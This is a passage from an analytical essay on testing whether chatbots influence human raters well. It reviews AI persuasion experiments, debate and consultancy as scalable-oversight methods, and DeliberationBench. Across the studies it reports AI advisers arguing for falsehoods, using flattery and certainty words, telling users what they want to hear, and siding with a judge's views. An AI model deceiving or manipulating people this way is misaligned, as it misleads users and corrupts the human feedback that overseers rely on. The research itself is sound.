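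Costello and colleagues' results are surprising if people are good judges of arguments. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people are, at least when judging someone else's arguments. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they say that people produce reasons lazily and with a bias towards their own side, but are more demanding of other people's reasons. They cite evidence that when small groups solve problems, whoever has the best solution is much more likely to convince the rest. Mercier and Sperber (2019) write that a mathematical proof convinces a competent audience even if it comes from a scoundrel. They also report an experiment in which people rated equally strong arguments much the same whether the source was trusted or distrusted.

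A proof contains everything a competent reader needs to check it, but an argument that cites a secret document or a laboratory result doesn't, so a listener can follow the reasoning and still reach a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues suggest that people respond to claims that look like facts because they can't verify them mid-conversation. A conversational style may make this worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot made people less sceptical even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think giving users a way to check the claims could restore some of that scepticism.

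People's own knowledge can also serve as a check on false arguments. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, then discuss five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In pooled data from the four experiments, AI advisers who disagreed with a participant persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The researchers estimate this gap at about 1 percentage point for participants who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

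Most of that change came from people who were right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance that an AI adviser could talk them out of the truth fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who were wrong, the chance that it could talk them into the truth fell only from 83% to 77%. This is probably because people who are confidently right often know why, and can use that knowledge to find the flaw in a false argument. This may also explain why Costello and colleagues found no asymmetry on average, since they had selected people who were unsure. But confidence is a poor sign of knowledge, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

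Discussion itself seems to favour true answers. In one experiment, some participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct, without any reasons. Among those who received no feedback on their answers, the message changed minds 25% of the time when it was true and 32% when it was false. In conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. If the true answers had just looked more plausible, the message alone should also have changed more minds when it was true.

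Conversation can expose a false position because whoever defends it has to stay consistent. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, assigned to argue for day 5, conceded in 54% of conversations about this question. Such failures may explain part of the overall advantage for the truth. When the researchers excluded the few conversations in which the AI conceded, the advantage shrank slightly and was no longer statistically significant, though its link with confidence remained. Excluding them may understate the advantage, since some concessions came after a participant had argued well.

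Even people who resist a false claim may not become warier of the adviser who made it. In another comparison, an AI adviser tried to talk participants out of the answer they were most confidently right about. When participants had received no feedback on earlier questions, an adviser that had been wrong on all four succeeded 48% of the time and one that had always been right succeeded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants learned the correct answer after each question, the adviser that had been wrong succeeded 21% of the time and the one that had been right 67%. The kidney question offers no such feedback, so a rater who has talked to a misleading chatbot several times may be no better protected than on the first day.

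Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, give some reason for more optimism. They paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers, the rate at which people went along with it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, but the rate did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. Jones and colleagues offered no money for accuracy, which may be why their participants were less alert.

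### When the persuader becomes more skilful

Liu and colleagues also compared Claude with human persuaders, whom they paid for success. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. With a human persuader, accuracy was 78.0% on questions where the persuader argued for the truth and 62.4% on questions where they argued for a falsehood. With Claude, it was 82.4% and 55.1%. If each argued for the truth half the time, overall accuracy would stay at 70.2% with the human persuaders and fall to 68.8% with Claude.

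These results give rough values for c and e. Truthful human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points. People would have got 29.8% of answers wrong alone, so the gain equals 26% of those errors. Deceptive human persuaders lowered accuracy by the same amount, which equals 11% of the answers people would have got right alone. In the final conversations of Jones and colleagues' last experiment, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, so its success rates measure c and e directly. The table's last column gives c/(c + e), the starting accuracy above which each persuader would do more harm than good.

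| Persuader | c | e | c/e | Harmful above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, Liu and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.4 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Liu and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Human, Jones and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 66% |
| GPT-5, Jones and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 55% |

In both studies the AI corrected more mistakes than the human persuaders did, but had a lower ratio of corrections to new errors. The evidence that the ratio differs is weak, because in the experiment by Jones and colleagues the gap between the human and AI asymmetries could be due to chance. Still, there is reason to expect the ratio to fall as persuaders improve. Neither the correction rate nor the new-error rate can exceed 1, so a persuader who could convince almost anyone of anything would have both rates, and therefore their ratio, close to 1. Jones and colleagues cite debate experiments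 that support this expectation.

The human advantage may also arise because people are bad at defending what they believe is false, rather than because listeners judge well. When human advisers had to argue against the answer they had given themselves, they succeeded 74% of the time for true answers and 26% for false ones. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a difference that wasn't significant. An adviser who sincerely believes a false answer doesn't have this difficulty, and a chatbot that follows instructions to argue for either side may not have it either.

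Greater skill could in principle help true conclusions more than false ones. Human advisers arguing for a true answer made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5, so a better-informed adviser can make a sounder case for the truth. But some persuasive methods work equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. Among AI advisers, Jones and colleagues found that flattery was correlated with success, although they didn't assign it at random. Liu and colleagues found that words expressing total certainty, such as "completely", accounted for part of Claude's advantage over humans.

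A model can also become more persuasive while becoming less accurate. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than an older version of about the same size, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The experiments concerned political positions without agreed answers, so they can't show how c and e changed. But they show that a company can't assume a more persuasive model is more truthful.

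A truth asymmetry measured with one chatbot may therefore not hold for its replacement. Suppose the company's first chatbot has the rates used earlier, correcting 40% of people who start out wrong and misleading 15% of those who start out right, while a new one has rates of 60% and 45%. On a question that 65% of people initially get right, the first chatbot raises accuracy to 69% and the new one lowers it to 57%. Anyone who tested the new chatbot only on mistaken people would see it correct 1.5 times as many as the first and conclude that it was better.

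## Testing a reflection procedure on questions with known answers

The company can also use known answers to choose between whole procedures before any rater sees the kidney question. It tries several procedures on questions whose answers the researchers know but the raters don't, and keeps the one that leaves the most raters with the right answer. The procedures can differ in anything the company can vary, including how many sides speak and how it combines the raters' answers. The company then uses the chosen procedure on the kidney question, hoping that whatever helped people find the truth will also help them judge well.

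Most of the evidence comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Those supervisors need ways to judge answers they can't check, and researchers can test such methods now on questions whose answers they can check. They have mainly compared two procedures, debate and consultancy.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. A typical experiment goes like this:

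1. The researchers take a question with one right answer and one plausible wrong one, and assign each answer to a debater. The debaters are often two copies of the same AI model.
2. Both debaters write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads what the other wrote and replies. They usually do this for three rounds in total.
4. The judge, who doesn't know the answer, reads the exchange and picks one.

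In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, and the judge can question the adviser before choosing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the rater can't tell whether the expert is honest. It also resembles ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy.

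The case for debate is that an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes and omissions. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, imagine two systems advising someone on a holiday, one recommending Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali system replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller probably wouldn't have thought of either point, but can easily see that the reply answers the objection. An opponent can also expose paltering by supplying the facts the other side left out.

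All this assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, and whether that is true depends partly on the judge. Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who corrects a bias once someone points it out will become less biased, but one who welcomes anything that supports the bias may become more biased.

### The early experiments

Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. The advisers were people, many from a university debating team, who could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. In 52% of the mistakes after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. When GPT-4 played the advisers, judges were about as accurate after consultancy as after debate, partly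 because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI advisers on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. With AI judges, more persuasive consultants reduced accuracy but more persuasive debaters increased it, so a more skilful persuader may be less dangerous if it has an equally skilful opponent. However, the debaters could again quote the story, and Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of it.

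In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI models as judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge hadn't seen, but it brought little or no advantage when everyone had the same information. In another version, the adviser chose which answer to defend, as real chatbots do. A judge who heard only this adviser was equally likely to believe it whether its answer was right or wrong. The judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers when the adviser faced an opponent.

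### Debates about unfamiliar technology

The judges in these experiments mostly had no opinion to begin with. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what people believed first. Their 507 participants answered questions about ten scientific and technical topics, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example on whether anyone has built a supersonic aircraft, and about half chose the false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded some research and gave up.

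Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in three rounds of at most 100 words per debater. Others questioned a single copy in a consultancy. Everyone in the table then answered the same specific question again.

| | Right before | Right after | Mistaken people who switched to the truth | Correct people who switched to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
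| **Consultancy** (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. If people had only been wavering, about as many should have switched to the wrong answer as to the right one. Debate's advantage over consultancy was that far fewer people gave up a right answer. It did not correct a larger share of mistaken people, so a company that tested the two procedures only on mistaken raters would have seen no reason to prefer debate.

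The result is still modest. The debate group happened to start lower, and chance could explain the difference between the final figures, 57.6% and 48.8%. Among people who had begun with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong. Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 on a 100-point scale after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy, where accuracy didn't improve. Raters who feel surer after a conversation may therefore have learned nothing from it.

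For the company's plan, it matters whether the improvement carries over to questions nobody debated. Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question they answered before the debate and 58.4% on the new one afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because the final accuracy was nearly the same as in the ordinary debate group. But the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be as much as 13 to 15 points in either direction. It is therefore unclear whether a debate about one aspect of supersonic aircraft helps people answer questions about another, and a question about kidneys is much less closely related.

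Combining several judges seemed to help. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each person's vote in proportion to their confidence. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. Individual accuracy among the same people rose by about 13 points, so voting enlarged the gain. The reason is partly arithmetic. If three judges are each right with probability p, independently of each other, a simple majority of them is right with probability

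3p² − 2p³.

If three judges each answer correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is correct 65% of the time when p is 60%, but only 35% when p is 40%. Voting strengthens whichever side most judges favour, so it improves accuracy only if the procedure has already brought the typical judge above 50%. People who read the same debate may also make the same mistake, which reduces the benefit. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy. Among the 127 people who discussed it in small groups, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after a discussion lasting three to ten minutes.

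AI judges gained less from debate than people did because the models already knew most of the answers. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The researchers also told AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief and had them discuss the debates in panels. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority abandoned the right answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted it. The rates were 25.8% and 17.7% with three judges, and 16.5% and 8.6% with seven. In seven-judge panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to hold the false belief may just have been harder to drop. Still, a company that replaced its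 raters with copies of one chatbot and let them confer would risk losing right answers that some of them had.

### Judges with strong views

People care more about kidneys than about supersonic aircraft, so the company also needs to know whether debate works on people who have already taken a side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several factual claims, for example that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite reference sources.

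Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both among people with mainstream beliefs and among sceptics. Consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points in the mainstream group but raised it by 5 among sceptics, so debate had a clear advantage only in the mainstream group. People in that group switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, similar to the pattern in the later study by Carro and colleagues.

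This tests conviction less than it seems to. The two camps were about equally accurate before debate (64% and 62%), so their general beliefs can't have determined most of their answers. A sceptic can accept that surgical masks work better than cloth ones without giving up an important belief. Confidence in the particular answer is a better measure of conviction. Among people who were wrong, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence but only 33.3% of those with high confidence.

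Consultancy also looks bad partly because the researchers made the adviser argue for falsehoods half the time. Judges were right in 83.9% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37.4% when it argued for a falsehood. At those rates, an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would have left people more accurate than debate did. A company might well have a chatbot that good on factual questions. But nobody knows how often a chatbot is right on the kidney question, which is a good reason to let both sides speak.

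### From facts to values

Suppose that debate keeps passing tests of this kind. The argument for then using it on value questions is:

1. On questions with known answers, debate moves people towards the right answer more often than away from it.
2. People weigh arguments about values by the same mental process as arguments about facts.
3. Slanted arguments mislead people no more on value questions than on factual ones.
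4. A value question has something for a judgment to get right.
5. So debate moves people towards better answers on value questions.

The experiments support the first premise for human judges, at least when the judges lack information that the debaters have. The other premises need separate evidence.

There is some reason to think that the mental process is the same. Irving and Askell point out that we can't cleanly separate values from facts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists a set of equations, a choice of restaurant and a choice between immigration policies as questions for the same procedure. For each, a judge has to follow an argument and notice when a reply fails. But Irving and Askell also cite research suggesting that reasoning plays only a limited part in moral judgment, and Michael and colleagues warn that debate might behave differently on ethical and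 political questions.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges most when the debaters could reveal something the judge hadn't seen, and hardly helped on tasks where everyone had the same information. The woman deciding about the kidney is closer to the second case, because she may already know how long each patient has waited and how many years each would gain, and her difficulty is weighing the two. People might do better than the AI judges did. An experiment with human judges on logic puzzles would be a better guide to the kidney question than another one on stories the judge can't read.

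The company could also test directly whether raters use the same skill on factual and value questions. It could give them good and bad arguments on factual questions, then on value questions. If the raters who change their answers only for good arguments about facts also change them only for good arguments about values, they probably use the same skill for both. If there is no such relationship, success on factual questions is little evidence of how a rater handles value questions.

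In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers slanted one side's speeches by rewriting them to include fallacies, jargon or extra length, or to rely on a first impression. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect, by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so slant in ordinary speeches may be less effective. However, training a chatbot to win debates would reward it for finding such tactics.

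The same amount of slant could matter more on a value question than on a factual one. Suppose that in a factual debate the evidence moves people 16 points towards the true side, and slant moves them 8 points towards whichever side uses it. People then move 24 points towards the truth if the true side uses slant, and 8 points if its opponent does. If the reasons on a value question are evenly balanced, the slant alone determines which way people move.

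The company could measure slant without an answer key by adding jargon to one side of the kidney debate, chosen at random, and seeing how far the answers move toward that side. If the answers moved by 8 points on factual questions and 20 on the kidney question, the premise about slant would be false.

Experiments cannot settle the remaining premise, that there is something to get right. Irving and Askell take the target to be the answer a person would give if she had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to help her avoid her biases. They call this reflective equilibrium, though it is closer to the full-information account. They also say that it may not be well defined for real people and that disagreements would remain. If Carlsmith is right that a person can have several informed selves who disagree, debate may lead the woman to one of them without making her answer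 any better than another self's. She would still have to pick an answer, and the record would not show that she had chosen it rather than discovered it.

The argument is strongest for the parts of a value question that resemble the test questions. If the woman prefers B because of a wrong figure, or because nobody told her what dialysis is like, an opponent can correct that just as in a debate about nuclear fusion. When she has the facts and only has to weigh them, the experiments on factual questions give the argument much less support.

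Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If a chatbot arguing one side persuades 44% of people with correct answers about technology to abandon them, the company has good reason not to let one argue one side of a question about kidneys, where nobody would notice the mistakes. This reasoning applies to procedures that present arguments. Ten minutes of quiet thought would also fail the factual test, because it can't teach anyone about fusion reactors, but it might still help someone find out what she cares about.

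### Questions in between

Some questions are closer to the kidney case and still have an answer the company can check. Forecasts are one kind. The company could ask whether a new rule for allocating kidneys will reduce deaths on the waiting list within two years. Nobody knows the answer during the debate, including the debaters and the researchers, so the judge has to weigh incomplete evidence. The usual penalty for a forecast is

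(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A rater who moves from 60% to 80% reduces her penalty from 0.16 to 0.04 if deaths fall, and raises it from 0.36 to 0.64 if they don't. A procedure that lowers the average penalty over many forecasts has improved people's judgment under uncertainty. Rahman and colleagues applied this penalty to people's confidence in their answers about COVID-19. It averaged 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, so after a consultancy people would have done better to admit that they had no idea.

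The factual parts of a moral question are closer still. The company could hold the full kidney debate and ask raters before and after it how many years each patient would gain. More accurate estimates would mean the debate had improved the factual basis of their preferences. But a debater who wins a factual exchange about survival may also make years of life seem like the only thing that matters, so the company should also ask both times how many years of life a year of waiting is worth. If that number changes after an exchange that was only about survival rates, the debate has changed the raters' values without giving them a reason to.

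For personal choices, the person's own later verdict can serve as the known answer. People choosing a holiday could be randomly assigned to a debate, a consultancy or neither, then asked on their return whether they would make the same choice again. Many would defend whatever they had chosen, and none would know what the other holiday was like. These problems should affect all three groups about equally, so a higher share of satisfied travellers in the debate group would still be evidence for debate, unless the debate had also changed what they count as a good holiday. This test covers only what people want for themselves, and doesn't extend to people who rate answers about kidneys, because they never have to live with the result.

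The 2018 debate proposal called for experiments on moral questions with biased human judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead used an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to decide debates between four other models on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. The researchers first asked each model repeatedly which side it favoured. They then measured persuasiveness, because they couldn't measure accuracy without an answer key.

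The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This advantage would help the woman only if the models' moral views were good, since a sincere debater with bad values would have it too. The judge may also have agreed with those views from the start. It chose the same side of a dilemma in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers think its prior beliefs played a substantial part. When GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing which side the model favoured, it rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant.

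When given a description of a judge who disagreed with them, the models often chose to defend the judge's side instead of the one they had favoured. A chatbot that can choose its side may tell a rater what she already thinks, so the company should assign the sides itself. The AI judge also favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns. If human raters do the same, their recorded values will depend on the speaking order. The company can prevent this by having both sides write at the same time.

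## Comparing influence with a deliberation process already trusted

The company can use questions with known answers to learn which procedures help people get facts right, but not where opinion on the kidney question ought to go. For that, it could compare its chatbot with a process that most people already accept as fair. It would hold a deliberative poll on the kidney question, see which way opinion moves, and check whether the chatbot moves raters the same way.

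Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench on this idea. They argue that people can agree a process is fair without agreeing on where it should lead. Participants in a deliberative poll also hear facts and objections they would otherwise miss, and change their minds mainly for reasons they endorse. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt state the assumption this requires: opinion changes in deliberative polls come mostly from good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. The evidence that learning drives those changes is mixed, as the polls in Manchester and Brussels showed.

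### Six chatbots and four polls

The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls, held from 2019 to 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. The proposals cover taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the behaviour of AI chatbots. The researchers left out immigration and some other subjects because the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

They then recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six AI models and rated the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The researchers randomly assigned three-quarters of participants to discuss their topic and the rest to talk about travel. In the policy chats, they told the models only not to reveal their own names or makers, because they wanted to see how the models influence people by default.

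For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the earlier poll. The table shows the p-value for each comparison, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed.

| | American policy | Rules for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| **Link with the polls after discussing the topic** | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
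| **Link with the polls after discussing travel** | p = 0.46 | p = 0.26 |
| **Change in the spread of opinion after discussing the topic** | +0.11 | +0.10 |

Chats and polls thus tended to raise support for the same proposals. The six models had similar influence, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures, including how accurate, compelling and enjoyable they found it.

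The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the original polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in those polls but did not narrow after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test this, that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, whereas people who disagree with each other push back.

The contrast in spread is also less certain than it looks. The rise in spread after the policy chats was not significantly larger than the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Some of the narrowing in the polls would probably have happened without deliberation, since opinions also converged in the control groups that Goyal and colleagues studied.

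### What a shared direction can show

The travel group showed no such link, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered and that chatting to an AI system or answering twice was not enough. But the travel group was only a third the size of the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a link would have been harder to detect. A more direct test would subtract the travel group's change on each proposal from the discussion group's change and compare the difference with the poll.

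A positive correlation also doesn't mean that chats and polls moved opinion in the same direction. Suppose a poll changes support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and a chatbot changes it by +0.2, +0.4 and +0.6. The correlation is perfect, yet the chatbot raised support for a proposal that the poll made less popular. A company therefore has to check each proposal too. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, especially where the chatbot's influence would benefit its maker. For example, one proposal in the benchmark would let chatbots use a person's past conversations without informing them. If a company's chatbot raised support for that proposal while the poll lowered it, the overall correlation could still be high.

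Chats and polls may agree for several reasons. Both may have given people the same useful information, such as how ranked-choice voting works. Or both may have had the same slant, since the people who write briefings and the people whose writing trains AI models may share many assumptions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that experts must choose what goes into the briefing materials and that nobody can make that choice neutrally. The models may also have learned during training what well-informed people tend to think, or even how these polls turned out, and nudged users towards those views without giving them good reasons.

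The company could separate some of these explanations. It could hold a new poll and run the chats before anyone publishes the results, so that the results could not have affected any model's answers. It could ask each model to choose a side and check whether people move towards that side even where the poll went the other way. It could also have a second team, with different politics, write another briefing for half of the poll's participants. If the two halves move in different directions, the choice of briefing explains much of the movement.

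Averages also don't show how individuals changed. If 100 people moved up by half a point on average, all of them could have moved up by half a point, or 30 could have moved up by 3 points, 10 down by 4 and 60 not at all. Hewitt and colleagues found that the link held within groups defined by party and by first opinion, which makes it less likely that the overall result came from one kind of person. But that finding can't show whether a particular rater changed her mind for a good reason.

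For the kidney question, the company could compare only one shift. A chatbot whose influence had nothing to do with the merits would match the poll's direction about half the time. Even if every good influence matched it, a match would be only twice as likely from a good influence as from one unrelated to the merits, which is a diagnostic value of 2. Using many proposals would make matching by chance less likely, but a chatbot with the same slant as the briefing would keep matching however many proposals the company added.

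### Why the benchmark is a poor training target

Hewitt and colleagues say that developers should not train models to score well on DeliberationBench. If a developer rewarded a chatbot whenever it changed users' views as the poll had changed its participants' views, training would reinforce whatever method worked, including flattery and one-sided arguments. The chatbot's score would improve even though its influence had become less like deliberation.

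Kroner Dale and colleagues add that a perfect correlation isn't ideal, because a chatbot might give people better information than the poll did and rightly move them the other way. They consider a correlation of zero or below concerning, but even when the correlation is positive, the model may have used faulty arguments to move people in the right direction. They want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and represents different views fairly.

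They also plan to replace most of the human participants with simulated users, because nobody can run a large experiment for every new model. The simulations would first have to match human results, and there is some reason to doubt that they will. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports that opinions diverge when groups of language models deliberate but converge in human groups. A simulated user in a one-to-one chat may behave differently, but chats and polls also seemed to differ in the spread of opinion, so errors in simulating that spread would affect the comparison.

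### A chatbot that only asks questions

The experiment by Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this kind of comparison within a single study. Each of its 1,173 participants considered one of three policies: police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (the American health programme for people on low incomes), or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. They read a neutral summary of the policy and rated it from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them questions, reflecting in writing, or watching an unrelated video, and rated the policy again. Finally, they discussed it in 391 groups of three and rated it a third time.

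The chatbot was instructed not to argue for either side, praise or criticise anyone's position, or try to make people less extreme. The table shows how far people moved on average, counting moves in either direction.

| | AI questioner | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During the seven minutes** | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| **From the first rating to the last** | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

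People who talked to the chatbot changed more before the discussion and less during it. Li and colleagues think the chatbot brought forward some of the rethinking that discussion would have caused anyway. Because the total change was nearly the same with or without the chatbot, they also infer that it did not systematically steer people.

The totals alone can't support that inference because they ignore direction. If 40 people in 100 move up by one point and 40 move down by one, the average movement is 0.8 points. It is also 0.8 if 80 move up by one point and nobody moves down, a pattern that steering might produce.

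Li and colleagues report better evidence than the totals. By the end, people had become about a third of a point less favourable to facial recognition and to work requirements, while opinion on broadcasting had hardly changed. The direction of these changes did not differ between the three conditions. The chatbot also doesn't seem to have made people's initial views more extreme. Immediately after the seven minutes, its users held views about as extreme as those of people who had watched the video, whereas written reflection had made views slightly more extreme.

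However, the comparison of directions comes from the end of the experiment, after participants had talked to two other people. Those conversations could have cancelled out a push from the chatbot. In the 88 groups with no opposing views, discussion also made people more extreme, however they had spent the seven minutes, so it was not a neutral corrective. A company that records a rater's answer right after a chat needs to know the direction of change at that point.

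A neutral questioner also has to choose its questions. One participant favoured the work requirement because people who receive help should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how that principle fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy before they can work. The question is fair, but it is also one of the main arguments against the policy. The participant kept the same rating after the chat and lowered it by one point after the discussion. Another participant opposed facial recognition, and the chatbot asked how a supporter concerned with public safety would answer the objection about privacy. The effects may balance if the chatbot challenges each side equally well, but if its objections to one side are stronger, it can steer people without stating an opinion.

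Li and colleagues acknowledge that even a carefully designed neutral chatbot could subtly influence public opinion, and that finding no bias on three policies doesn't rule this out. They recommend publishing the chatbot's instructions and auditing such systems further. The company could start by checking whether opinions shift in the same direction after the chat as they do when people who saw only the video discuss the same policy. This would provide a human comparison from the same week on the same question, although ten minutes of typing in a group of three is a much weaker standard than a deliberative poll.

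### Who validates the trusted process

The main objection to using a trusted process as a standard is that it needs validating too.

1. The company counts its chatbot's influence as good because it resembles the influence of a deliberative poll.
2. This is a reason only if the poll's influence is good.
3. If the company shows this by comparing the poll with some other trusted process, the same question arises about that process.
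4. If it has a test that works without such a comparison, it could apply that test to the chatbot and leave out the poll.

The fourth step is less damaging than it looks, because a test may be too slow or expensive to run on every new chatbot but practical for one poll. The company still needs such a test, and critics doubt that anyone has shown why deliberative polls change people's minds. Sanders tested five explanations for the changes at the 2009 European event: the kind of people who attended, what they learned, the quality of the discussions, pressure to conform, and the influence of the politicians and experts who spoke. None accounted for the changes in all the attitudes he studied. He may have missed a real cause because his measures were indirect. For example, he relied on participants' own accounts of how good the discussions were. But without knowing what changed people's minds,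 nobody can be confident that it was mostly good reasons.

In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) coded who said what to whom, and how well they justified it, when 284 Americans took part in an online deliberative poll in 2004. Well-justified arguments that one participant addressed directly to another predicted changes of opinion more consistently than gains in knowledge did. This is partly reassuring, because well-justified arguments should change minds. But Westwood also points out that people can treat a developed argument as a sign of quality without examining it, and that using someone's name makes a message more persuasive. A chatbot addresses every message to one person, so it may have this advantage whether or not its arguments are sound.

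The way researchers judge these events may also be circular. Anicker points out in *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology* that organisers use deliberative theory to design a procedure, and researchers use the same theory to decide what effects to expect from it. If the theory is wrong about what makes discussion fair, organisers may build the mistake into the event and researchers may then fail to look for it.

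Defenders reply that the best-known distortions have not appeared to any great extent. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues checked whether members of small groups became more alike, became more extreme or gave way to dominant members. They found no routine or strong pattern of these effects, only a faint tendency to become more alike, and they stress that the results depend on how organisers design the event. Fishkin is one of the authors, but the finding about extremes agrees with Sunstein's view of these polls. The results are evidence against some ways the process could go wrong, but not against a slanted briefing that moves every group in the same direction.

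A different defence is that the final opinions in these polls count as the public's considered judgments because of how people reached them, whether or not they are true. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* quotes the argument that opinions which survive opposing arguments and good information deserve more weight than first impressions, even if they haven't changed. This gives governments a good reason to take a poll's results seriously. It helps the benchmark much less, because a chatbot that produces the same shifts in opinion hasn't put anyone through the same process.

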